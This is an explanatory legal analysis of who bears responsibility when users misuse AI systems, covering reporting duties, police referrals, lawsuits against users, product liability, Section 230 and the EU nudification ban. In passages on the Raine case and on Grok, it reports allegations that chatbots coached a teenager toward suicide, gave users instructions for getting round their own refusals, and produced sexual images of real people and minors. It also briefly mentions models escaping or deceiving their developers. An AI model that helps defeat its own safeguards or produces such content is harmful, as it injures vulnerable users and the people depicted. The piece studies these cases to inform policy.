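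California's law has a particularly high threshold. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The kind of critical safety incident most relevant to misuse by a user is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Critical safety incidents also include some thefts of a model and some cases in which a model escapes or deceives its developer. The hacking campaign of 2025 happened before the law took effect, but it probably would not have qualified anyway.

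The European code might have covered that campaign. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. The firm would have had to decide whether a few successful intrusions made the breach serious. Developers who have not signed the code must still report serious incidents without undue delay under the AI Act's general duty, if their models are powerful enough for it to apply.

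The Cloud Security Alliance explains that the separate duty in Article 73 falls on providers of high-risk AI systems. Such systems include certain ones for hiring, education and medical care, but a general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so a provider has to check when they apply to its product.

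Image misuse is much more likely to trigger a duty. A provider must report a sexual picture of a child whether or not the user got past a safeguard. US law doesn't require the provider to search for such material, so a firm that searches harder takes on more duties to report. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

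Under the Take It Down Act, by contrast, the victim has to start the process. Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The act mainly covers services that host what users post, and it clearly covers X, where people shared Grok's pictures. A separate image generator that shows a picture only to the person who requested it may fall outside the removal rule, although that person could still commit a crime by publishing it. On a social network, thousands of people may see a picture before the 48 hours are up.

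Data-breach laws apply when misuse exposes someone's information, not when it only produces a general description of how to pick a lock. If a jailbreak makes a company's support chatbot reveal another customer's address, the company may have 72 hours to tell a European regulator. All 50 US states have their own breach laws, with different definitions and deadlines, and other rules cover banks, hospitals and critical infrastructure. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends legal advice on this. A firm should get that advice before an incident, because three days leave little time to work out which country's rules apply.

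Reporting deadlines start at different moments. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, California's when it discovers one, and the GDPR's when the company becomes aware of the breach. A vague internal process can therefore delay a report unintentionally. The best protection is to record who learned what and when, and to send an incomplete report on time and correct it later.

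### When should a firm tell the police about a user?

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its monitoring flagged conversations about violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, its threshold for a referral. It contacted the police after the shooting.

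It later emerged that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referring accounts, since a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. It said it would have referred the original account under the new rules, and it promised a direct contact with the Canadian police.

Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack eight months later, since the police might have found no grounds to act. But the ban by itself protected OpenAI's service more than it protected the public, because a person who loses an account can still act on their plans. The case for reporting a user to the police is strongest when the firm has already judged them dangerous enough to ban for violence and trained reviewers are still worried after reading the whole conversation.

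False alarms are the main argument against a low threshold, because real plans are as rare among users as malicious requests are in a filter's traffic. Imagine a service with 500 million users, 50 of whom discuss a real plan for an attack in a given year. Reviewers correctly refer 40 of them to the police, but also wrongly refer one in every 100,000 harmless users. The police then receive about 5,000 wrong tips along with the 40 correct ones, so fewer than 1% of the tips are correct.

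People wrongly reported to the police would include novelists, frightened teenagers and people who want help with violent thoughts. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for them, and the fear of one may stop others from seeking help. Police in some countries would also use such reports against dissidents, so a firm that operates worldwide can't simply send every worrying conversation to the local authorities.

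A reasonable policy would require a person to read the context before any referral, and would not depend solely on whether a threat is "imminent". Specific preparation, access to weapons, a named victim and returning repeatedly to the same plan should all count, even without a date. A second reviewer should check the decision unless waiting would be dangerous. The firm should send only the relevant conversations, state what it doesn't know, and note that a chatbot's interpretation is not evidence of what the user intends. It should also look for new accounts belonging to anyone it bans for planning violence.

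Reviewers will get some borderline cases wrong. The firm can at least record why it did not refer someone and review the case if that person returns. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI might have reconsidered its decision when the second account appeared, but only if it had recognised whose account it was.

### When should a firm sue its users?

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten defendants in a federal court in Virginia without knowing who they were. It later named the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group's members collected customers' access keys that had been exposed online, used them to enter its Azure OpenAI service, and altered what the service could do. They then sold access to others with instructions for making harmful pictures, including intimate images of celebrities.

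The lawsuit did more than closing accounts could. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group then began blaming one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to identify others. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement. Collecting money from defendants in several countries would be difficult, but disrupting the business may have been worth the legal costs even if Microsoft recovers nothing.

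xAI's lawsuit of July 2026 was against one man, who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The alleged conduct is very serious, and a firm has good reason to want such a user punished. But the case differs from Microsoft's in ways that make it less useful as a response to misuse. Stopping one user does little about a product that thousands of others have misused, whereas Microsoft was going after people who supplied the means to many customers.

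The defendants also gained access differently. Storm-2139 allegedly broke in with stolen keys, so Microsoft could show wrongdoing without proving that its image filters worked well. A firm that sues someone for misusing a product it offered to the public is likely to face questions about what the product allowed, and the defendant may demand records of how the filters worked, whether they flagged the requests, and what the firm knew about similar abuse. When xAI sued, it already faced lawsuits from people depicted in Grok's images, and those people would be interested in the same records.

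Such a suit may also help the firm argue publicly that users, not its own design, caused the harm. Even if the claim against the user is true, outsiders should therefore judge the suit by what it achieves for the people in the pictures, such as an order to delete the pictures or the identification of others who received them. Damages paid to the firm wouldn't help those people unless it passed the money on.

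A civil suit makes most sense against an organised group that sells access or methods, especially when the firm needs a court's help to identify its members or take down its websites. If someone is making sexual images of children, the firm should report them to NCMEC and cooperate with the police before it considers suing. The police can seize devices and look for children who are still in danger, and a firm that sues too early could alert the suspect, who might then destroy the evidence.

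## Is a firm liable for harm done by a user who broke its rules?

SpaceX is suing at least two people in the United States who allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material, Claims Journal reports. SpaceX could still be liable even if those people are guilty, because the law can hold both a wrongdoer and a careless manufacturer responsible for the same harm. Liability is mostly a matter of state law, so the answer varies by state. Few courts have ruled on AI models, and most of those rulings deal with preliminary questions.

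### The defence in four steps

A firm that blames its users is usually making this argument:

1. The user acted deliberately.
2. The firm's terms forbade what the user did.
3. The firm had reasonable protections in place.
4. When someone deliberately defeats reasonable protections, that person and not the firm causes the harm.

Many abusers act deliberately, but this doesn't show that the firm was careful. If a thief walks into a hotel room that has no working lock, the guest may have a claim against the hotel even though the theft was deliberate. Similarly, a user who badly wants a forbidden picture may get it just by asking.

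A firm's terms of service protect it less than it might hope. They don't bind someone who never agreed to them, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger uploaded. They may not bind users either. A federal judge in California ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The ruling decided only where a privacy lawsuit should be heard, but xAI could have the same problem whenever it relies on those terms against a user. A ban can also count against the firm that wrote it, because forbidding sexual images of real people is evidence that the firm expected someone to try to make them.

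Warnings help firms in some cases. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case about false statements by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's disclaimers meant no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact. Those disclaimers were addressed to the reader, whose belief was the issue, but a warning does not stop a user who wants to hurt somebody.

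### How much protection is reasonable?

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard to look after it. If B is the burden, or cost, of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, then leaving the precaution out is negligent when

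B < P × L.

This assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. A filter only reduces it, from P₀ to P₁, so the useful version is

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 2%. The expected harm falls from $5 million to $2 million. The filter therefore saves $3 million for a cost of $2 million, and a firm that leaves it out looks negligent. The result can change if the assumptions do:

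| Filter | Yearly cost | Chance of harm falls from 5% to | Expected harm avoided | Does leaving it out look negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2 million | 2% | $3 million | Yes |
| Same filter, but attackers adapt to it | $2 million | 4% | $1 million | No |
| Same filter, plus $1.5 million in business lost through wrong refusals | $3.5 million | 2% | $3 million | No |
| Cheaper, weaker filter | $1 million | 3% | $2 million | Yes |

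Courts rarely have these numbers, and a jury usually decides whether the firm behaved as a reasonable one would. But the two sides are still likely to argue about the factors in the formula. The firm will stress over-refusal, and the victim will stress the size of the loss, which is very hard to express in money when the harm is a sexual image of a child. Both will need results from tests with adaptive attackers to show how much a filter reduces the risk.

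An industry's common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs had none. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices. An AI firm therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally lax. OPB reports that Virginia accuses Grok's makers of falling below industry practice, alleging that they "stripped out industry-standard safeguards".

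A firm's efforts to prevent harm also count in its favour. The Georgia court treated OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce false statements as showing that it had not been negligent. However, a state trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and the case involved no malicious user.

A victim must still show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented this particular harm. The $2 million filter prevents three out of five such harms, so if the court accepts statistics as proof, a victim could argue from them alone that the filter would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The cheaper filter prevents only two out of five, so a victim could not prove this from the average alone, even though a firm that left the filter out would look negligent. The victim could prove it with the firm's logs, which would show what the user typed, so that an expert could run the same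 request through the missing filter.

### Is the model a defective product?

Product liability depends more on the product than on the care taken in making it. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. In California, a claimant can also prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, if the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

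A firm may argue that a chatbot's answer isn't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become critically ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book. In May 2025, however, a Florida federal judge, Anne Conway, ruled that the chatbot company Character.AI and Google had to face a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide, as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reports. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was ruling only on whether the case could proceed, and the parties later agreed to settle.

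A maker also has to consider uses it doesn't want. American courts have required car makers since the late 1960s to take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash, because crashes are foreseeable even though cars aren't made for crashing. Jailbreaks are foreseeable in the same general way. OpenAI calls them endemic, and xAI had already filed tens of thousands of child-exploitation reports before it put an image editor on X. North Carolina's attorney general called the use of Grok to demean women "entirely predictable", according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. His remark is an accusation, but any image company would struggle to show that such use was unpredictable.

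The case against a firm is much stronger if it knew about the particular jailbreak. Once a researcher has reported a working method, the firm can no longer say that it didn't expect harm from that method, and each further week without a repair or a temporary block becomes harder to defend. The legal test also covers what the firm should have known, so ignoring reports would not protect it, and methods that users share in public may count against it too.

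Under this rule, a firm that tests its model thoroughly creates a written list of weaknesses that a future opponent could use against it. Testing less would still usually be a mistake, though some lawyers may be tempted to advise it. The firm would lose its best evidence of care, and Oregon already lists inadequate red-teaming among its complaints about Grok.

The firm's best reply is that no feasible design stops every attack, which the evidence on refusals and filters supports. But a claimant only needs to point to a reasonable design that would have prevented the harm in question. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal court in New York rejected a claim against the maker of Tylenol over the death of a woman who took capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. The package had several tamper-resistant features, and the court accepted that the maker did not have to produce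 a package that nobody could defeat.

A firm is in much the same position as Tylenol's maker if a new universal jailbreak gets past its several working layers of safeguards, but not if it put an image editor on a social network without a working check on the finished picture. Competitors' products can show that better safeguards were feasible, as when ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the edits that Grok made for Reuters. The comparison should include how much the stricter product hinders honest users, but refusing to undress a stranger in a photo hardly hinders them at all.

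### When does a user's crime break the chain?

Lawyers call an event a superseding cause if it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. A crime by a third party often does, but under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a careless party stays liable if the likelihood of that crime was what made its conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves a lock off a door is careless because a thief might get in. The same reasoning could apply to an AI firm that fails to filter abusive requests, since the filter is needed because some users will make them.

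The quality of the firm's protections therefore decides most cases, and the last step of its defence adds little. If the protections were inadequate, the user's deliberate abuse doesn't excuse the firm, because that abuse was the danger it should have guarded against. If they were reasonable, the firm was not negligent and usually doesn't need to argue about who caused the harm. Some states divide damages according to fault, so the user's guilt can still affect how much the firm pays.

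Courts have been more reluctant to hold a maker liable when someone far removed from it uses its lawful product to commit a crime. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty of careful marketing to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the connection between them was too remote. A gun maker has no contact with the weapon after selling it, so the gun cases fit a downloadable model better than a service like ChatGPT, where the firm runs the model for every request and can refuse.

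OpenAI is making some of these arguments in a Florida lawsuit brought by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law generally doesn't require anyone to warn of another person's crime, though courts have made exceptions, such as for a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person.

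Even if OpenAI is right about warnings, it could still be liable for a badly designed product, because a design claim doesn't depend on the firm knowing about a particular gunman. What the firm knew matters a great deal to a failure-to-warn claim, and OpenAI would find it harder to plead ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge case because it had banned that attacker's account over conversations about violence eight months before the shooting.

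### Is the output the firm's own content?

A firm can avoid these questions if it is immune from the claim. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory message on X, the victim can generally sue the user but not X. The law doesn't protect a service from claims over information the service helped to create or develop, and it doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions.

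An AI firm can argue that the user is the real author because the user chose the subject, uploaded the photograph and typed the instruction, which the model only carried out. The opposing argument is that the model produced the picture from the user's dozen words. This argument seems stronger, because the statute removes protection from anyone responsible for creating the content "in part", and it is hard to say that an image generator had no part in creating an image.

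The closest rulings concern social networks. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes most of the rulings in the table, and *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes *Suddeth*.

| Case | What the software did | Ruling on Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Ryan v. X* (2024) | Moderated users' content | Protected |
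| *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) | Recommended a dangerous "challenge" video to a child | Not protected |
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Enhanced or revised advertisements | Depends on how much Meta contributed |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Helped an advertiser write and polish scam advertisements | Depends on how much Meta contributed |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Spread scam advertisements to more users | Protected |

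The same judge decided *Bouck* and *Suddeth* on the same day, and both concerned Chinese stock scams. The main difference was that the *Bouck* plaintiffs said Meta's generative AI had helped make the advertisements. Their claims survived in March, but the judge had to assume that their allegations were true, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, point out. By June the plaintiffs had lost anyway, according to Eric Goldman's blog. Losing immunity only means that a firm has to defend itself on the facts and the rest of the law.

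None of these cases involved somebody who deliberately got past a chatbot's safeguards. Lawfare argues that when a user asks Grok whether a video is real, Grok's answer may be the platform's own information even if a user posted the video. It relies on *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which a federal appeals court examined each claim and each piece of information separately. Under that approach, SpaceX might be responsible for a picture Grok generated but protected against some claims for hosting a copy that a user later posted. It would have a weaker case for protection when Grok's own account posted the picture, as it did in replies on X.

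Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identifies the Tennessee teenagers' case against xAI as a possible test of Section 230. In a purely procedural ruling, a federal judge has refused to pause a separate class action by women depicted in Grok's images or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

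Section 230 used to be especially valuable because it could end a case before a firm had to hand over internal documents, but it may now be less useful for this. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeals against rulings that had denied it immunity, because a company has no right to appeal such a ruling immediately (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit covers California, where many AI firms are based. A firm denied immunity there will usually have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal.

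A firm may instead argue that the output is its own speech, protected by the First Amendment. It can't easily claim Section 230 protection as well, because that covers other people's speech. In a second alert, Crowell & Moring warn that features which generate new content could lose both protections. They discuss an August 2026 ruling in which a California judge found that social media feeds mostly reflect users' interests and do not express the platforms' own views. The platforms have appealed.

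Courts have so far been cautious about the free-speech argument. Conway declined at that early stage to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. In the Florida State case, the widow argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. xAI has challenged a Minnesota law as an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", CBS News reports. The judge left the constitutional question open and refused to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had waited three months to sue.

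### What did the firm say about its safeguards?

Virginia and Oregon are suing under consumer protection laws over what the companies told the public, which mostly avoids the argument over who caused the images. If a firm says its product is safe when it isn't, the statement can be unlawful whether abusers used jailbreaks or plain requests.

According to Popular AI, Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented which safeguards they had and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks. The allegedly deceived consumers include ordinary people with X accounts. The Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Recent Press Releases* (2026) refers to "false reassurances that their data and images would be safe on the platform". This framing is clever because these people may have broken no rules and may never have used Grok.

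Oregon makes a similar claim about misleading assurances, and also alleges that the companies did not disclose significant defects they knew about. It further argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was an "unconscionable" trade practice, meaning roughly one so unfair that the law forbids it. This goes further than Virginia's claim because it could succeed even if the companies had promised nothing. But it depends on what protections were reasonable, which makes the companies' argument about determined users relevant again.

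City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) relies on a similar city ordinance. No court has yet ruled in any of the three cases on whether anyone was deceived.

The companies can argue that a vague claim such as "safe" is sales talk that no reasonable person takes literally, or that a specific claim was true when they made it. Section 230 may also protect them. A California federal judge found that it barred claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe when it contained scam apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The judge dismissed the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to file a revised complaint.

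The Google ruling is a real obstacle for the states, but it concerned apps made by other people. Grok's pictures come from SpaceX's own model, and much of the states' case is about the company's safeguards. If a court accepts that difference, the ruling won't help SpaceX much.

A firm that makes specific statements about its safeguards risks a deception claim. Investigators can check X's statement that it screens every prompt and output against logs and test results, which they can't do with a promise to take safety seriously. Saying as little as possible is risky too, as Oregon's claim about undisclosed defects shows. The safer course is to publish what a safeguard covers, how the firm tested it and how often it failed, and to correct the description when the product changes.

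### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They allege that ChatGPT coached him.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also raised a misuse defence, arguing that Raine had broken terms that required a parent's consent for users under 18 and forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. It listed misuse and unforeseeable use among the causes of his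 death.

This defence resembles SpaceX's, but a malicious user intends to harm someone else, whereas Raine was vulnerable and the safeguards were supposed to protect him. A firm can foresee that a teenager in a crisis will ignore the terms of service and persist after a refusal. His parents also allege that ChatGPT gave him instructions for getting past its refusals, much as Virginia says Grok did for its users.

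The 100 referrals can support either side. They show that a safeguard was working, and OpenAI can argue that it did what a reasonable firm would do. They could also show that the system detected the danger many times and kept the conversation going. A court would need to know what ChatGPT said between the referrals, and whether it could feasibly have done more than give another referral.

In many states a court can reduce an award if the injured person was partly at fault, so OpenAI may argue that the user's own conduct should reduce what the family recovers. That argument would not work against a woman whose colleague made a fake nude picture of her, because she was not at fault.

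Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and lawsuits over both deaths blame ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to pause the case about Soelberg's death while the California courts dealt with the one about his mother's. These cases are harder to classify because Adams was an outside victim, like the targets of malicious users, but the claims describe a disturbed man whose condition the chatbot worsened, rather than a user who deliberately got past its safeguards.

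The Raine case had produced no reported ruling on liability by early December 2026. In January a San Francisco judge ordered the case and similar ones to be handled together, which lets them share evidence and preliminary rulings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts 12. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported in November that the families were still pressing their claims in his court.

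Eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated but separate lawsuits against OpenAI on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the accusations resemble those that Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A model already on sale by then stays under the 1985 rules unless the firm later modifies it substantially. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the firm was careless.

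Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use". The directive's introductory text extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", giving as examples misuse by children and by a machine operator who loses concentration. This might well cover a teenager who talks his way past a refusal. A criminal who spends six hours building a jailbreak is much less like either example, and a firm will say that his misuse was unreasonable.

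Article 13 is worse for the firm. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the firm's liability to the victim. The introductory text gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness, which is very close to a jailbreak. The firm can still argue that its product wasn't defective because only a determined criminal could misuse it. The injured person's own fault can also reduce the award, as in many American states.

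Article 15 prevents firms from using a contract to exclude or limit this liability. Courts can order a firm to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that the product was defective unless the firm proves otherwise. This could matter a great deal in jailbreak cases, because the logs usually belong to the firm. If a firm fails to supply a necessary security update that was within its control, it can't defend itself by arguing that the product was safe at launch.

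However, the directive may not cover many of the people whom malicious users harm. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of some personal data. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself, so a woman depicted in a fake nude image would need evidence of psychological harm, such as a diagnosis of depression, or would have to sue under national privacy law. The directive's introductory text also excludes information from what counts as a product. A firm whose chatbot gave an attacker instructions will surely argue that the harm came from information, and courts will have to decide whether a badly protected chatbot is a defective product or just a source of dangerous text.

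### Should firms pay even when they were careful?

Some people want to avoid arguments about whether a firm's protections were reasonable by imposing strict liability, which makes a person responsible for harm without any proof of carelessness. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable for any injury the tiger causes, whatever precautions the owner took. American product liability is also called "strict", but a claimant still has to prove a defect, which for a design usually means arguing about what was reasonable.

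The case for strict liability starts with the harm that remains after a firm satisfies the Hand formula. In the earlier example, the firm that bought the $2 million filter still left $2 million a year in expected harm. Victims bear that loss under negligence unless the culprit can pay, whereas strict liability shifts it to the firm, which then has a reason to keep looking for improvements. If another precaution costs $500,000 and halves the remaining risk, it saves the firm $1 million in expected claims, so the firm would adopt it without waiting for a victim to discover that it existed.

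Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the firm was careless. This is a serious advantage because the firm knows far more than any victim or judge about what its model can do and which safeguards it rejected. The legal economist Steven Shavell described another advantage in 1980. Negligence law encourages a firm to be careful when it does something risky, but strict liability also makes it consider how much of that activity to do. An AI firm might decide that an image editor is worth offering to vetted professionals but not to everyone on a social network.

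The main objection to liability is that firms don't receive all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm could drive useful products off the market. Suppose a biology model brings $10 million a year in benefits to patients, earns its maker $1 million and causes $2 million in expected harm. Society is better off with the model, but a maker that had to pay for the harm would withdraw it. Over-refusal would probably get worse too, since a firm loses only a little business by wrongly refusing a request but could be sued for wrongly answering one.

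Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last effect is plausible because a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the final product itself. The effect on open models would probably be severe, because developers would carry a risk they can't control once people have downloaded their models. Supporters of strict liability can reply that this risk is a good reason not to release the most dangerous models, but it hardly justifies losing harmless ones.

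Strict liability also works badly if the firm can't pay. Character.AI, a frequent target of such lawsuits, is in bankruptcy proceedings, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *All Oregon DOJ News* (2026) describes a plan to auction its platform. A catastrophe could bankrupt a much larger company, and because a firm can lose no more than it owns, it has too little reason to prevent harms that exceed its assets. Compulsory insurance would help, though insurers would first have to estimate risks that nobody has measured well.

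Strict liability would not end arguments about causation either. If a poisoner used both a chatbot and a library book, a court would still have to decide whether the chatbot's answer made any difference. Causation is much easier to establish for a sexual image of a real person, because the image itself is the harm and the model produced it.

Image editors are a better candidate for strict liability than chatbots in general, because the victim is usually a stranger who took no risk and agreed to nothing, the firm holds the records, and society loses very little if the firm is cautious and refuses to make revealing edits. For written answers, where useful and harmful information overlap and much of it is already public, a negligence rule with good access to the firm's records seems better.

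## Which laws require the safeguards themselves?

The authorities can act against a firm under the laws in the table even if no victim sues, whereas a private lawsuit tests the firm's safeguards only after a victim has come forward.

| Law | Who must comply | What it requires | Does a user's deliberate circumvention excuse the firm? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification tools | Providers of AI systems in the EU, and professional users | No system meant for making such images; "reasonable and adequate" safeguards on other systems | Only if the safeguards were adequate against foreseeable circumvention | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
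| EU Digital Services Act, systemic-risk duties | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess serious risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against them | Usually, if the firm had assessed the risk and acted on it | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, and search engines | Assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures | Usually, if the measures were proportionate | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
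| Minnesota's nudification law (on hold) | Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service | Don't let users nudify pictures of identifiable people | The law contains no such excuse | $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use |

### The EU ban: purpose or missing safeguards

Nudification is the use of software to turn an ordinary picture of a person into a nude or sexual one. The EU banned it by amending the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release gives the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that firms had to end the forbidden practices by that date, so products already on sale were not exempt.

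The text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material. A provider, meaning the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name, can break the ban in either of two ways. One is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. The other applies to any system, whatever its purpose, if both of these are true:

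- The forbidden output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

The ban therefore applies to a system either because of its purpose or because it lacks adequate safety measures. A website that advertises nude pictures of anyone's classmates is banned for its purpose alone, while a general image editor like Grok's would be banned only if its safeguards were inadequate.

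According to the regulation's introductory text, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The text suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. It also requires the provider to plan for foreseeable circumvention. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had argued in April that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable for jailbreaks. The final law gives providers most of that protection, but one that learns of a working jailbreak must take reasonable steps to correct it.

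The hardest word to interpret in the ban is "reliably". The regulation gives no success rate at which an outcome becomes reproducible, so it is unclear whether a method that works once in every 100 tries would count. The introductory text is less strict than the article because it accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood, but a court can use it only to interpret the article, not to replace it. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The most useful addition to the guidelines would be a success-rate threshold, or at least a method of testing.

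The ban is also narrower than its popular name suggests. It does not cover a realistic picture of someone partly undressed, or of a woman with her hijab removed, if the picture shows no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images from Grok included people in swimwear and underwear, so an unknown and possibly large share of those images would have been outside the ban even if it had been in force.

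The regulation is more lenient with users of these systems than with providers. The AI Act defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation that uses a system, except for purely personal purposes. The word has a different meaning elsewhere in this subject. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An employee who gets a nude picture by accident has not broken it, and neither has a design studio that uses a badly protected editor for innocent work. A man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour at home may not be a deployer, though he may be committing a crime under national law.

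Two provisions help legitimate users. A system intended for intimate pictures can stay on the market if it reliably collects and demonstrates the consent of the person shown, which allows services used by adult performers. The rule on child abuse material allows authorised testing where national law permits it. Without that exception, a firm could not lawfully check whether its safeguards worked.

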